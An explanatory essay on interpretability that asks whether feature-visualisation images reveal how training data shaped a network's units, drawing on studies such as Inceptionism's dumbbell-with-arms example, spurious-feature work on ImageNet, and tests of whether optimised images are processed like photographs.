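# Does feature visualisation explain how training data shaped a model's internal components?

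## What feature visualisation shows, and what an explanation of training history would need

Feature visualisation is a way to study a trained neural network by producing an input, usually an image, that strongly activates one chosen part of it. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the core idea in 2009 as activation maximisation. It became a standard tool in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of neural networks do.

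People tend to draw two conclusions from the resulting picture. If it is full of wheels, they say that the part detects wheels. They may also say that the training data must have contained many wheels, and that those wheels explain why the part exists. Anyone who has the network can test the claim about detection by feeding in more images. The claim about training concerns a process that ended before the picture was made.

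### How training turns data into weights and units

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. A training program runs the network on a small batch of examples from the training data and measures how wrong its outputs are, which is called the loss. The program then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody specifies that the network should contain a wheel detector, so if one appears, the usual presumption is that detecting wheels lowered the loss on some unidentified examples. A photograph of a bicycle makes small changes to very many weights, and later batches change the same weights again, so the finished network has no separate record of each example's effect.

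Chance also affects the finished network, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. A number called the seed fixes both. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over possible finished networks. The dataset shapes that distribution, but two runs on identical data with different seeds can still give different networks.

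A *unit* is a part of a network whose activation a researcher can measure on an input, such as a neuron or a channel. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) defines a unit as a function that takes an input and returns a single number, and the function includes everything between the pixels and the neuron. A channel in an image network applies one filter at every position, so it returns a grid of numbers, which researchers reduce to a single number by taking the average or the maximum. A *feature* is a property of the input to which a unit responds, such as a curved edge, a wheel, or a word at the start of a sentence.

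Units and features do not pair off neatly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show a unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, to foxes and also to car bodies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to pull such mixtures apart. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. It takes a vector h of activations, converts it into a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, and rebuilds h from that list:

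z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a simple function that sets most entries of z to zero, and the SAE is trained to make ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is an SAE *latent* with its own column in W_dec. That column is a direction in the original model's activation space, and researchers interpret the latent much as they would a neuron. In the main set-up of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), an SAE for one layer of the language model GPT-2 has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. A latent depends on both the model's training and the SAE's, so an explanation of where it came from has to cover both.

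### Making an input, and finding one

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on an input x. Feature visualisation looks for the input

x̂ = arg max over x of [ a(x) − λ R(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty, the regulariser, that grows as x departs from natural images (by being noisy, for instance), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the usual way of solving this, gradient ascent. The program begins with an image of random pixels. It computes how much the activation would rise if each pixel changed a little, and how much the penalty would rise, and then it changes all the pixels at once:

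xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ

The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ are small, and their ratio ε₂/ε₁ takes the place of λ. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps for most of their images. Nguyen and colleagues show that without a penalty, the procedure for the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet ends in an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but a person sees as high-frequency noise.

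Feature visualisation uses nearly the same method as training, but it changes the input while the weights stay fixed, instead of changing the weights while the examples stay fixed. It uses no training examples directly, so anything in the picture that derives from the training data must have come through the weights or through a regulariser built from real images.

The older and simpler alternative is to search through existing inputs. A researcher runs a collection of inputs, called the *probe data*, through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most strongly, called its *maximally activating examples*. The probe data need not be the training data. Bykov and colleagues, for example, plot the "Siberian husky" output of the classifier ResNet18 over the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Validation images are deliberately kept out of training.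 The highest activations come from images of dog sleds with several dogs, and many pictures with snowy backgrounds also score high.

Nguyen and colleagues list four drawbacks of searching for images that activate a unit. The search takes a pass over a large image set for every unit. The most informative image may not be in the set. The images found can be ambiguous, since a unit that is active on a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Finally, a long list of images is hard to condense into one description. People often look at only the top nine, which can all show one kind of input even when the unit responds to several.

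Found examples, though, are real and cover the whole range of activation, whereas optimisation tends to return one extreme. Olah and colleagues give a case in which the two methods correct each other. The basic optimised image for one GoogLeNet unit suggests the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they generated several optimised images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that fur was the common element. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

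### What the unit does, what the data held, what made the unit

Three questions hide behind a picture full of wheels:

- What does the unit respond to now?
- What did the training data contain?
- Which of those data made the unit what it is?

Examining the network shows what its components do now, and examining the dataset shows what the data contains. Neither shows how the data shaped the components, because that requires knowing what would have happened if the network had been trained on other data.

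What a unit responds to can differ from what shaped it during training. The noisy bell pepper image activates its unit strongly, but it would be odd to infer that ImageNet contains such noise. A dataset may also contain many examples of something for which no unit emerges. Interpreting a picture is harder when a unit responds to wheels and the data contained wheels, but other round objects mostly shaped the unit.

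Optimised images can sometimes reveal a property of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on ImageNet pictures with swapped colour channels, and the network's optimised images had the swapped colours too. They had built their regulariser, a generator network, to reproduce images that look like ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the swapped colours most likely came from the classifier's weights. They propose using the method to find bugs that scramble colours unnoticed. This is a good result for the method, but it concerns a property that every training image shared and does not show which images gave rise to any particular unit.

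The word "cause" makes the three questions easy to confuse. Olah and colleagues say that optimisation separates "the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They mean causes of an activation, which a researcher can test by keeping the weights fixed, changing the input and checking whether the activation changes. If removing the branch from a picture of a bird leaves the activation unchanged, the bird was the cause. The relevant cause of the unit itself is its training, and testing that requires comparing a network trained on certain data with one trained without it. Editing an input can't replace that comparison, so evidence that a unit fired because of a wheel gives very little support to the claim that the unit exists because of wheels.

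Biologists have long kept such questions separate. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions about animal behaviour, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to AI. The question of development is how a machine acquired its behaviours, and training datasets are among the possible answers. Even when the question is how a model works now, knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to know what it contributes to the rest of the computation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out from the history of neuroscience.

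The researcher Naomi Saphra argues for studying how models develop during training. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she warned that important-looking structures in language models may be vestigial, left over from training and no longer in use. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, criticises methods that analyse only a model's final state, because without knowing how a system developed it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". If she is right about vestigial structures, researchers also need to check the presumption that a detector exists because it is useful, and a picture of what activates the detector cannot help them do that.

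### The data effect

A claim that some data made a unit what it is becomes testable once it has a number attached. Let D be the training dataset, S a part of it (all the pictures with wheels, say), and m a measure taken on a unit after training, such as how well its activation separates images with wheels from images without. The *data effect* of S on m is

E[m after training on D] − E[m after training on D without S]

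where E is the average over random seeds and everything else about the training procedure stays the same. A positive value means that including S raises the measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call a quantity of this form "mean influence". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) presents a close relative, a score for how far a model has memorised an example: the expected change in its prediction on that example when the example itself leaves the training set.

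The averages are needed because results vary with the random seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) models the result of any one retraining as an expected value plus noise that averages to zero, and adds that all measurements taken on the same run share that run's randomness. Measuring five hundred units after a single retraining therefore still samples only one seed.

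An example's average influence can hide how much its effect varies between training runs. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes two hypothetical bad examples: deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and deleting the second raises it by 1% one time in ten. Their mean influence is equal, but someone who plans to retrain once would rather delete the first, while someone who plans many runs and will keep the best has reason to delete the second.

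The data effect, as defined, describes a training procedure, but people usually want to know about a particular network, such as the one a published visualisation comes from. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this point about data attribution generally: when training is random, methods can predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, but some of the variation between models does not come from the data. They suggest fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the data. This gives an answer about the specific model that holds for that seed.

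### Finding the same unit again

The definition assumes that one can find "the unit" in a second network. Researchers do this by feeding the same probe data to both networks and looking for units whose activations rise and fall together. They can't match units by index because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. The wheel detector might be channel 55 after one run and channel 210 after another.

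Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then computed the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit on the same layer of another. They first paired each unit with its best match, allowing several units to share the same match, and then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The two methods agree for many units. For the rest, the one-to-one match is often much worse, perhaps because one network uses six units to cover faces where the other uses five, which leaves the sixth without a close match. Even the best matches in the first layer had correlations ranging from near 1 down to about 0.3. Some units have no counterpart, though the four networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%).

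The problem persists in larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count two neurons as matched only if each is the other's nearest neighbour by correlation. Across language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grows as the total neuron count raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to about a fifth. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so these figures do not directly measure the effect of changing the seed, but they suggest that a neuron picked at random from a large model may well have no clear match in another model.

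SAE latents add a second source of uncertainty because they depend partly on the SAE's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues got a milder result in their GPT-2 set-up. They trained 96 SAEs and counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average a latent recurred in about three quarters of the other SAEs, but many latents recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Directions can be compared here because all the SAEs describe the same model. If the model itself is retrained, its activation space has new coordinates, so matching by activations on shared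 inputs is again safer.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team trains an image classifier and finds a wheel detector. They score how well its activation separates images with wheels from images without them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and it scores 0.80. They then remove every wheel picture from the training data, retrain with a new seed, and find that the matching unit in the new model scores 0.75.

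The drop of 0.05 could be due to chance rather than the missing wheel pictures. When the team trains several more networks on the full dataset, the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.06. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.05 or more would appear in over a quarter of such comparisons even if wheel pictures had no effect. If the averages stayed at 0.80 and 0.75, the team would need about twelve runs on each dataset for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

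This comparison can still mislead. If the team chose the original unit because it was the best wheel detector in its network, its counterparts in other runs will tend to score lower whatever happens to the data, so the team has to choose units by the same rule in every run. Removing pictures also shrinks the dataset, so a fair comparison would either remove equally many pictures without wheels from the control run or replace the wheel pictures with others. Wheel pictures also contain cars and roads, so the experiment measures the effect of removing all of these together.

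Suppose the difference holds up under these checks. The wheel pictures then raise the unit's score by about 0.05, but networks trained without them still have a unit that scores 0.75. Most of the unit's selectivity must come from something else, maybe pictures of plates and clocks. The optimised images for the two sets of networks might look much alike, and a reader shown one of them would have attributed the unit's selectivity to the wheel pictures.

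### Resemblance, association and retraining

The weakest evidence about a unit's origin is that its most activating inputs resemble something in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues mention a case from neuroscience in their survey, in which images optimised for a macaque's neurons resembled the monkeys and human nurses it often met. Those encounters may have shaped the neurons, but to go beyond resemblance one would want a comparison animal that had never met those monkeys or nurses.

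A readable unit may reflect little of what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent from the text that activated it, then tried to use the explanation to identify where the latent was active. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. Some of the random models had never been trained, so any common theme in the texts that activated their latents had to come from the input text, the architecture or the SAE. However, latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (the words or word pieces that a model reads), and they did not become more complex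 in later layers as those of trained models did. A latent for something abstract is therefore better evidence of learning than a latent for a single word, though it still does not identify the training data responsible.

*Association* is stronger. Here a researcher compares several models, or several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and asks whether the unit appears where the data have some property and is absent where they do not. Dravid and colleagues made a simple comparison of this sort by applying their matching method to untrained networks. They found only a marginal number of matches, which did not grow systematically with size, so training of some kind is the likely source of the shared neurons. *Position* (2026), which criticises most interpretability work for neglecting the ultimate cause of the structures it finds, argues that one can be confident in a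 link that recurs throughout training and across different settings. This seems too generous for links between a unit and particular data, because models with different datasets usually differ in other ways too, and nearly everything changes together during a single run.

A *retraining test* deals with this by deliberately removing, adding or altering part of the training data. The experimenter trains again with the rest of the procedure unchanged, and compares matched units over enough seeds to estimate the effect of the data. A null result needs careful interpretation. If pictures of bicycles and pictures of cars would each have been enough to produce a wheel detector, removing either group alone may change nothing, although removing both would. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call computing influence by retraining "typically prohibitively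 expensive", which is why much work relies on influence functions, which use gradients to estimate what reweighting an example would do. A university laboratory could train a small image classifier twenty-four times, but not a large language model.

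## Dumbbells with arms: reading a training set off a picture

The best-known attempt to infer training data from an optimised picture is *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post from June 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with random noise and adjusted the image to raise a classifier's score for a class such as "banana". The results were poor until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They presented the pictures as a way to check what a network had learned. For example, a network should learn that a fork needs a handle and a few tines and that its colour does not matter, and an optimised picture of a fork can help show whether it did.

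Dumbbells failed the check because the post's four optimised images for that class show them with muscular arms attached. The post suggests that the network has "maybe" "never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." The next sentence drops the hedge and says that visualisation can help correct "these kinds of training mishaps". The post does not say how many of the training photographs of dumbbells include arms.

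The same post introduced the pictures that became known as DeepDream. Each began as a photograph, which was changed to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of the network already responded to. *Feature Visualization* writes the objective as the square of the layer's activations, so the units that are already most active get the largest push. Clouds turned into animals, including hybrids captioned "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird". The post's explanation was that this network had been trained mostly on images of animals. Starting from random noise, a network trained on MIT's photographs of places produced fantastical architecture.

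In these two cases the authors used a known dataset to explain the pictures, which is safer than guessing the dataset from the pictures. The comparison is still loose, because the two networks differed in their labels as well as their photographs, and the animals were generated from an image of clouds while the buildings were generated from noise. The starting image matters a lot, since the authors found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. But it is easy to believe that a network trained on animals produces more animals than one trained on buildings.

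Inferring the dataset from a picture is harder. A picture of a Camel-Bird doesn't show that the training set contained one, because such images are what the authors call a "remix" of learned features. The proportions of the training data are also hard to recover. A classifier that has to distinguish many dog breeds may need many units for dogs even if dogs are a small part of its training data, so a picture crowded with dogs is weak evidence of how many dogs were in the photographs.

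### From arms in the picture to arms in the data

The guess about dumbbells rests on four claims:

1. The optimised picture contains arms.
2. Arms raise the classifier's score for "dumbbell".
3. Dumbbells in the training photographs came with arms.
4. That pairing made the score depend on arms.

Anyone can check the first claim by looking at the four images, although the shapes are distorted and the post does not explain how the authors chose the images.

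The way the optimiser works gives some support to the claim that arms raise the score. Each step changes the pixels in whatever direction improves the objective, so an arm that emerges from noise probably improved it. The objective may not have been the dumbbell score alone, however. A classifier converts its scores s into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the probability of class k rises either when its own score rises or when the scores of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing down the alternatives is often the easier route. If the Google team maximised the probability, arms could have appeared because they counted against some similar class usually photographed without people. Optimised images can also contain plain artefacts. The same article reports that asking for several images that differ from one another can make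 unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in them. A researcher could settle the matter with the trained network alone, by comparing its scores for photographs of dumbbells without arms, arms without dumbbells, and both together. The post describes no such test.

Finding out whether the dumbbells in the training photographs came with arms requires looking at the dataset. ImageNet has a dumbbell class and about 1,300 training photographs per class, so if the team used ImageNet, one person could count the photographs with arms in an afternoon. A single photograph of a dumbbell lying on a floor would refute the claim that the model never saw one without an arm. Dumbbells could still have appeared with arms usually or just often, and the optimised picture can't be used to tell which.

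If the count showed that nearly every dumbbell had an arm, the pairing would be the obvious explanation for the dependence, but not the only possible one. A unit that responds to smooth, shaded cylinders would be active on both a dumbbell's handle and a forearm. In a classifier that relied on this unit, an arm would raise the dumbbell score somewhat even if no arm had ever appeared next to a dumbbell in training. Such mixtures do occur, as in the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

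The cause may instead be photographs that the dataset lacks. Training penalises a classifier for treating arms as dumbbells only if the dataset includes arms under other labels. Adding enough of those photographs might remove the classifier's dependence on arms without any change to the dumbbell photographs. Anyone fixing the classifier needs to know which explanation is right to decide whether to add pictures of dumbbells or of arms.

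There is a further problem with the guess, which is that it concerns the wrong proportion. "Never shown without an arm" is a statement about how often arms occur among dumbbells. For an ideal classifier, the evidence that an arm provides for the class depends on a ratio:

P(arm | dumbbell) / P(arm | other classes)

To take invented numbers, if every dumbbell photograph contains an arm and so do 20% of other photographs, seeing an arm multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 5. If 15% of dumbbell photographs contain a certain gym bench and only 0.01% of other photographs do, seeing the bench multiplies the odds by 1,500. Real networks only approximate this calculation, but an object that appears in few dumbbell photographs and almost nowhere else can be a stronger cue than one that appears in all of them but is also common elsewhere.

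### What the regulariser adds

An arm in an optimised picture might also come from the regulariser. *Feature Visualization* arranges regularisers on a range from weak to strong. With none, the result is noise like the bell pepper image in the previous section. A weak regulariser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step, which suppresses real edges as well as noise. Other regularisers shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Most of the paper's pictures were made with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

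Learned priors come further along. These are models of what real images look like, trained on real images. At the far end, the researcher searches a dataset instead of optimising. Strong regularisers give realistic pictures, but according to the article they also bring a risk of misleading correlations.

The usual learned prior is a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The optimiser adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images that the generator can make. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used this method to make images for the output units of CaffeNet, and they are far easier to recognise than earlier ones. The paper argues against searching through real images partly because the search needs images similar to the training set, which may not be available. A generator has part of the same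 requirement, because it also has to learn from a set of photographs.

A small invented model shows how the generator can add an arm. Let d be the amount of dumbbell in a picture and r the amount of arm, both between 0 and 1, and let the classifier's score be

s = 2d + c·r

where c is the effect of arms. If the optimiser can change d and r freely, it sets d to 1 and adds an arm only when c is positive. Now suppose the generator learned from photographs in which every dumbbell came with an arm, so that it can only make images with r = d. The score becomes (2 + c)·d, and the best picture has a full arm in it whenever c is greater than −2. The arm appears if the classifier ignores arms, and even if arms count moderately against the class. Such a picture would be right about the photographs behind the generator and wrong about the classifier.

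The colour-swapped CaffeNet in the previous section shows that pictures made with a generator can still reflect the model under study. But *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that with a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from that model.

Training images can also influence a visualisation through the image the optimisation starts from. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) wanted to show the different kinds of image that activate one unit. For an output class, they grouped its roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters according to the network's own activations, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimisation from that average. This method can keep the picture close to the training data even when another class's unit responds to it more strongly. The classifier's top label for some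 images optimised for "grocery store" was "custard apple" or "fig", apparently because many real grocery photographs show rows of fruit.

Their results for "bow tie" are directly relevant to the dumbbells. One picture shows a person wearing a bow tie, and someone who saw only that picture might guess that the network was never trained on a bow tie without a wearer. Other pictures for the same unit show two people in bow ties, cats in bow ties, and a tie alone on a white background. The clusters come from the training set, so it did include ties without wearers.

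The 2015 dumbbells belong near the weak end of the range, because a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels carries no information about arms. *Feature Visualization* notes that the Google team also explored Gaussian mixture priors for their class pictures. These simple statistical models might contribute colour or texture, but probably not a whole forearm. The arms most likely came from the classifier's weights.

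The article's claim that optimisation separates causes from mere correlates is useful here. The photographs that most activate the dumbbell class might all contain arms simply because people photograph dumbbells in use, whether or not the score depends on arms. If optimisation starts from noise, with only a weak regulariser, and still produces an arm, that is better evidence that the score depends on arms. But the picture is evidence only of what activates the unit, so it leaves open how the classifier came to rely on arms.

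### Studies that checked the photographs

Researchers call a feature *spurious* when a classifier relies on it to recognise an object it isn't part of, as the arm would be for the dumbbell. Two studies looked for such features across ImageNet and, unlike the 2015 post, examined the training photographs.

Singla and Feizi (2021) began *Salient ImageNet* with a robust ResNet-50, a classifier trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it. Optimised images are much easier to read for such networks. For each of 232 classes, they ranked the 2,048 units in the layer before the output by average activation times the unit's weight for the class, and kept the top five. This gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit, each judged by five paid workers. The workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, chosen from those the network assigned to the class, along with heatmaps of the active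 regions and versions of the images optimised to activate the unit further. In 160 pairs, across 93 classes, a majority judged the unit's feature to be spurious, meaning separate from the main object. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five units' features spurious.

The optimised images played a small part in these judgements. In their written reasons, workers used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the optimised images, 29 times. The instructions had told them to look at the optimised images when the heatmap was unclear.

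To test whether other classifiers relied on these features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that most activated a unit and added noise only to the active region. For example, a standard ResNet-50 classifies drakes (male ducks) with about 95% accuracy. Adding noise to either of two spurious features, one of which was the water, lowered accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered accuracy by less than 5.

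Some of this gap arises because the water fills more of the picture and so received more noise in total. The authors therefore raised the noise on the bird until its total matched or slightly exceeded the water's. The drops for the bird grew to between 8 and 17 points, still far below those for the water. They report similar trends in other classes, but their figures are mixed. For the coucal, a kind of cuckoo, this stronger noise on the bird caused a drop of 42 points, while noise on the spurious feature caused a drop of 28. The jacamar, another bird, shows the same reversal.

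There is good evidence that water affects the drake score and that at least a few dozen of the training photographs contain water. The experiment does not change the weights, so it cannot show that those photographs made the score depend on water.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They wanted features that are enough to trigger a class when the object is absent, which they call harmful. They also used a robust ResNet-50, but studied directions in activation space instead of single neurons. For each training photograph of a class, they multiplied every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for that class, and then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products vary most. The class score then splits exactly into

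s_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l. They optimised an image for each of the leading directions, starting from plain grey so that nothing in the picture came from a photograph.

A person then looked at ten directions per class. A direction counted as spurious if its optimised image was dominated by something other than the object, its top training photographs consistently showed the same thing, and its heatmaps mostly missed the object. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person then removed doubtful cases, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

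Neuhaus and colleagues use the hummingbird class as their worked example. An image optimised for one direction shows a bird feeder and no hummingbird. In the training photographs of hummingbirds, they found a feeder in 15% and part of a feeder in another 15%. A reader who applied the dumbbell reasoning to this image would have concluded that the network had maybe never been trained on a hummingbird without a feeder, when about 70% of the photographs had none. They also found that these feeders appear in no other ImageNet class, so every training photograph with one was labelled "hummingbird". The image was optimised for one direction rather than for the whole class, so the comparison with the dumbbells is not exact. It still shows that a companion object can dominate an optimised image while appearing in a minority of the training photographs.

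They then built a test set of 75 real photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the object. Most came from OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs. An image qualified only if at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified it, so the error rates on this set overstate how often such mistakes happen. To avoid this problem in a smaller check, the team collected ten photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, chosen without consulting any model. The robust classifier labelled six of the ten "hummingbird". When they removed the positive contribution of the spurious direction from the score, the number fell to three, and the average probability of "hummingbird" fell from 0.57 to 0.13. This experiment links the feeder, the direction and the class score, although only on ten pictures.

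Dumbbell is also among the 100 classes, so some companion object is enough to trigger it, but that object may not be an arm. The closest parallel to the 2015 story is "puck". A strong model classified all 75 test photographs without a puck as "puck", and the authors conclude that the classifier never learned the object, because the puck is tiny or out of sight among the ice hockey players in the training photographs.

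Neuhaus and colleagues attribute these features mainly to the training set. Their chief reason is that classifiers with quite different designs make the same mistakes after training on the same photographs, which is evidence against a quirk of one architecture. They also compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version in which bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes. They scored each model by the chance that a real photograph of a class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A perfect score is 1.

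| Training of the ViT-B classifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.931 |

The improvement fits the idea that missing contrasts are part of the cause, since training a classifier to label feeders as feeders penalises it for labelling them as hummingbirds. But ImageNet-21k also has many more images overall, and the pattern has exceptions. Two models with a different architecture, Swin, scored only 0.808 and 0.820 after training on the larger set.

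A direct test would be to train the same classifier with and without the feeder photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues considered discarding or down-weighting photographs that contain a spurious feature, but to repair the classifier rather than to test where the feature came from. They rejected the idea because someone would first have to relabel the photographs in every affected class, and even sorting them by α_l would leave much of that work to be done by hand.

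## Class units in Inception-V1: are optimised images processed like natural ones?

Using an optimised image to infer what the training photographs showed assumes that the network processes the image roughly as it processes a photograph. On this assumption, if an arm in an optimised image raises the dumbbell score, a photographed arm should raise it too, through the same intermediate units. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) tested this assumption on Inception-V1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

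### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test uses the class units in the network's last layer, one for each ImageNet class. Their purpose is known because training pushed the "cat" unit, for example, to respond to photographs labelled as cats. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. A good optimised image for the "cat" unit should activate those earlier units too.

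The team recorded all the activations in a layer for one image, did the same for a second image, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists. This correlation depends only on the rank order of the values. It is 1 if the order is the same in both lists and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For each layer, they averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- r_same: two photographs of the same class
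- r_other: photographs of two different classes
- r_opt: a photograph and an optimised image for the same class

They then rescaled the result so that photographs fix both ends of the scale:

s = (r_opt − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

A value of 1 means an optimised cat image and a cat photo produce activations as similar as those of two cat photos, while 0 means they are no more similar than those of a cat photo and an aeroplane photo.

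The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest has 802,816 activations, so comparing every pair of ImageNet's validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. The team instead picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity measure s stays close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rises in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. They object that it should match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns, but doesn't for much of the network.

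The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems. The optimiser works directly on a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it must end up in a state that activates that unit, whatever happened earlier. The paper also cautions that similar activations in late layers do not show that the same paths led to them.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the low values. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a cat's ear in the corner of one image does not match the same ear in the centre of another. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, whereas optimised images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, so some of the dissimilarity may come from layout. The scale also magnifies small differences where r_same and r_other are close, although the analysis leaves out the few layers where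 the gap was below 0.01. The check covers ten classes in one network, and the paper says that other networks might give different results.

Measurements on another classifier support the same conclusion. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made class images for a ResNet-50 with a standard version of the method from *Feature Visualization*. The network assigned only 21% of them to the intended class, even though they had been optimised to raise that class's score. The figure was 29% with MACO, a newer method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. The network gave one MACO image for "Maltese dog" a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". Görgün and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and chose the settings, so the figures may be somewhat pessimistic.

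### Why distance from the training data matters

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to study a model and those it learned from. Here the optimiser causes the shift by producing images unlike the training data. A reviewer asked whether the images failed the check simply for this reason, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the photographic baselines with two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15% of accuracy. NINCO contains photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class.

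In both datasets, two photographs of the same class produced far more similar activations than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. The authors conclude that either the shift plays no role, or the optimised images are much further from the training data than NINCO is. The comparison is imperfect because both photographs in each pair come from the same shifted dataset and may share its peculiarities. A closer parallel would pair ordinary photographs of cats with, say, drawings of cats. Still, a very large shift seems the more likely explanation, since the optimised images look like no photograph.

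A large shift matters for claims about training because training judges the weights θ only by their average loss on the n training examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

and the optimised image x̂ is not among the x_i. Nothing in the sum rewards or penalises the network for its response to x̂. That response is a by-product of how the network extends what it learned to inputs unlike any it saw, which also depends on the architecture and the random starting weights.

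A small invented example shows how loose the connection can be. Suppose the training data consist of three points, at x = 0, ½ and 1, where the correct output equals x. Two functions fit them perfectly:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + x(x − ½)(x − 1)

Between 0 and 3, both functions have their highest output at x = 3, where f is 3 and g is 18. The training points are equally compatible with either value, so we can't learn anything about them from the height of the peak. Optimising an image carries the same risk, because the search for the highest activation can leave the region of natural images. Regularisers, including learned priors, limit this to varying degrees.

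This makes an optimised image weak evidence about the training data. It is still some evidence, because the weights came from the data, and a property that all the photographs shared, such as the swapped colour channels in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, can appear in the optimised images. A detail in the image for one class is harder to interpret. The arm in the dumbbell image could reflect photographs of people lifting weights, or it could be a pattern that raises the score only when combined with the other odd patterns in an optimised image.

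### Two functions with the same extremes

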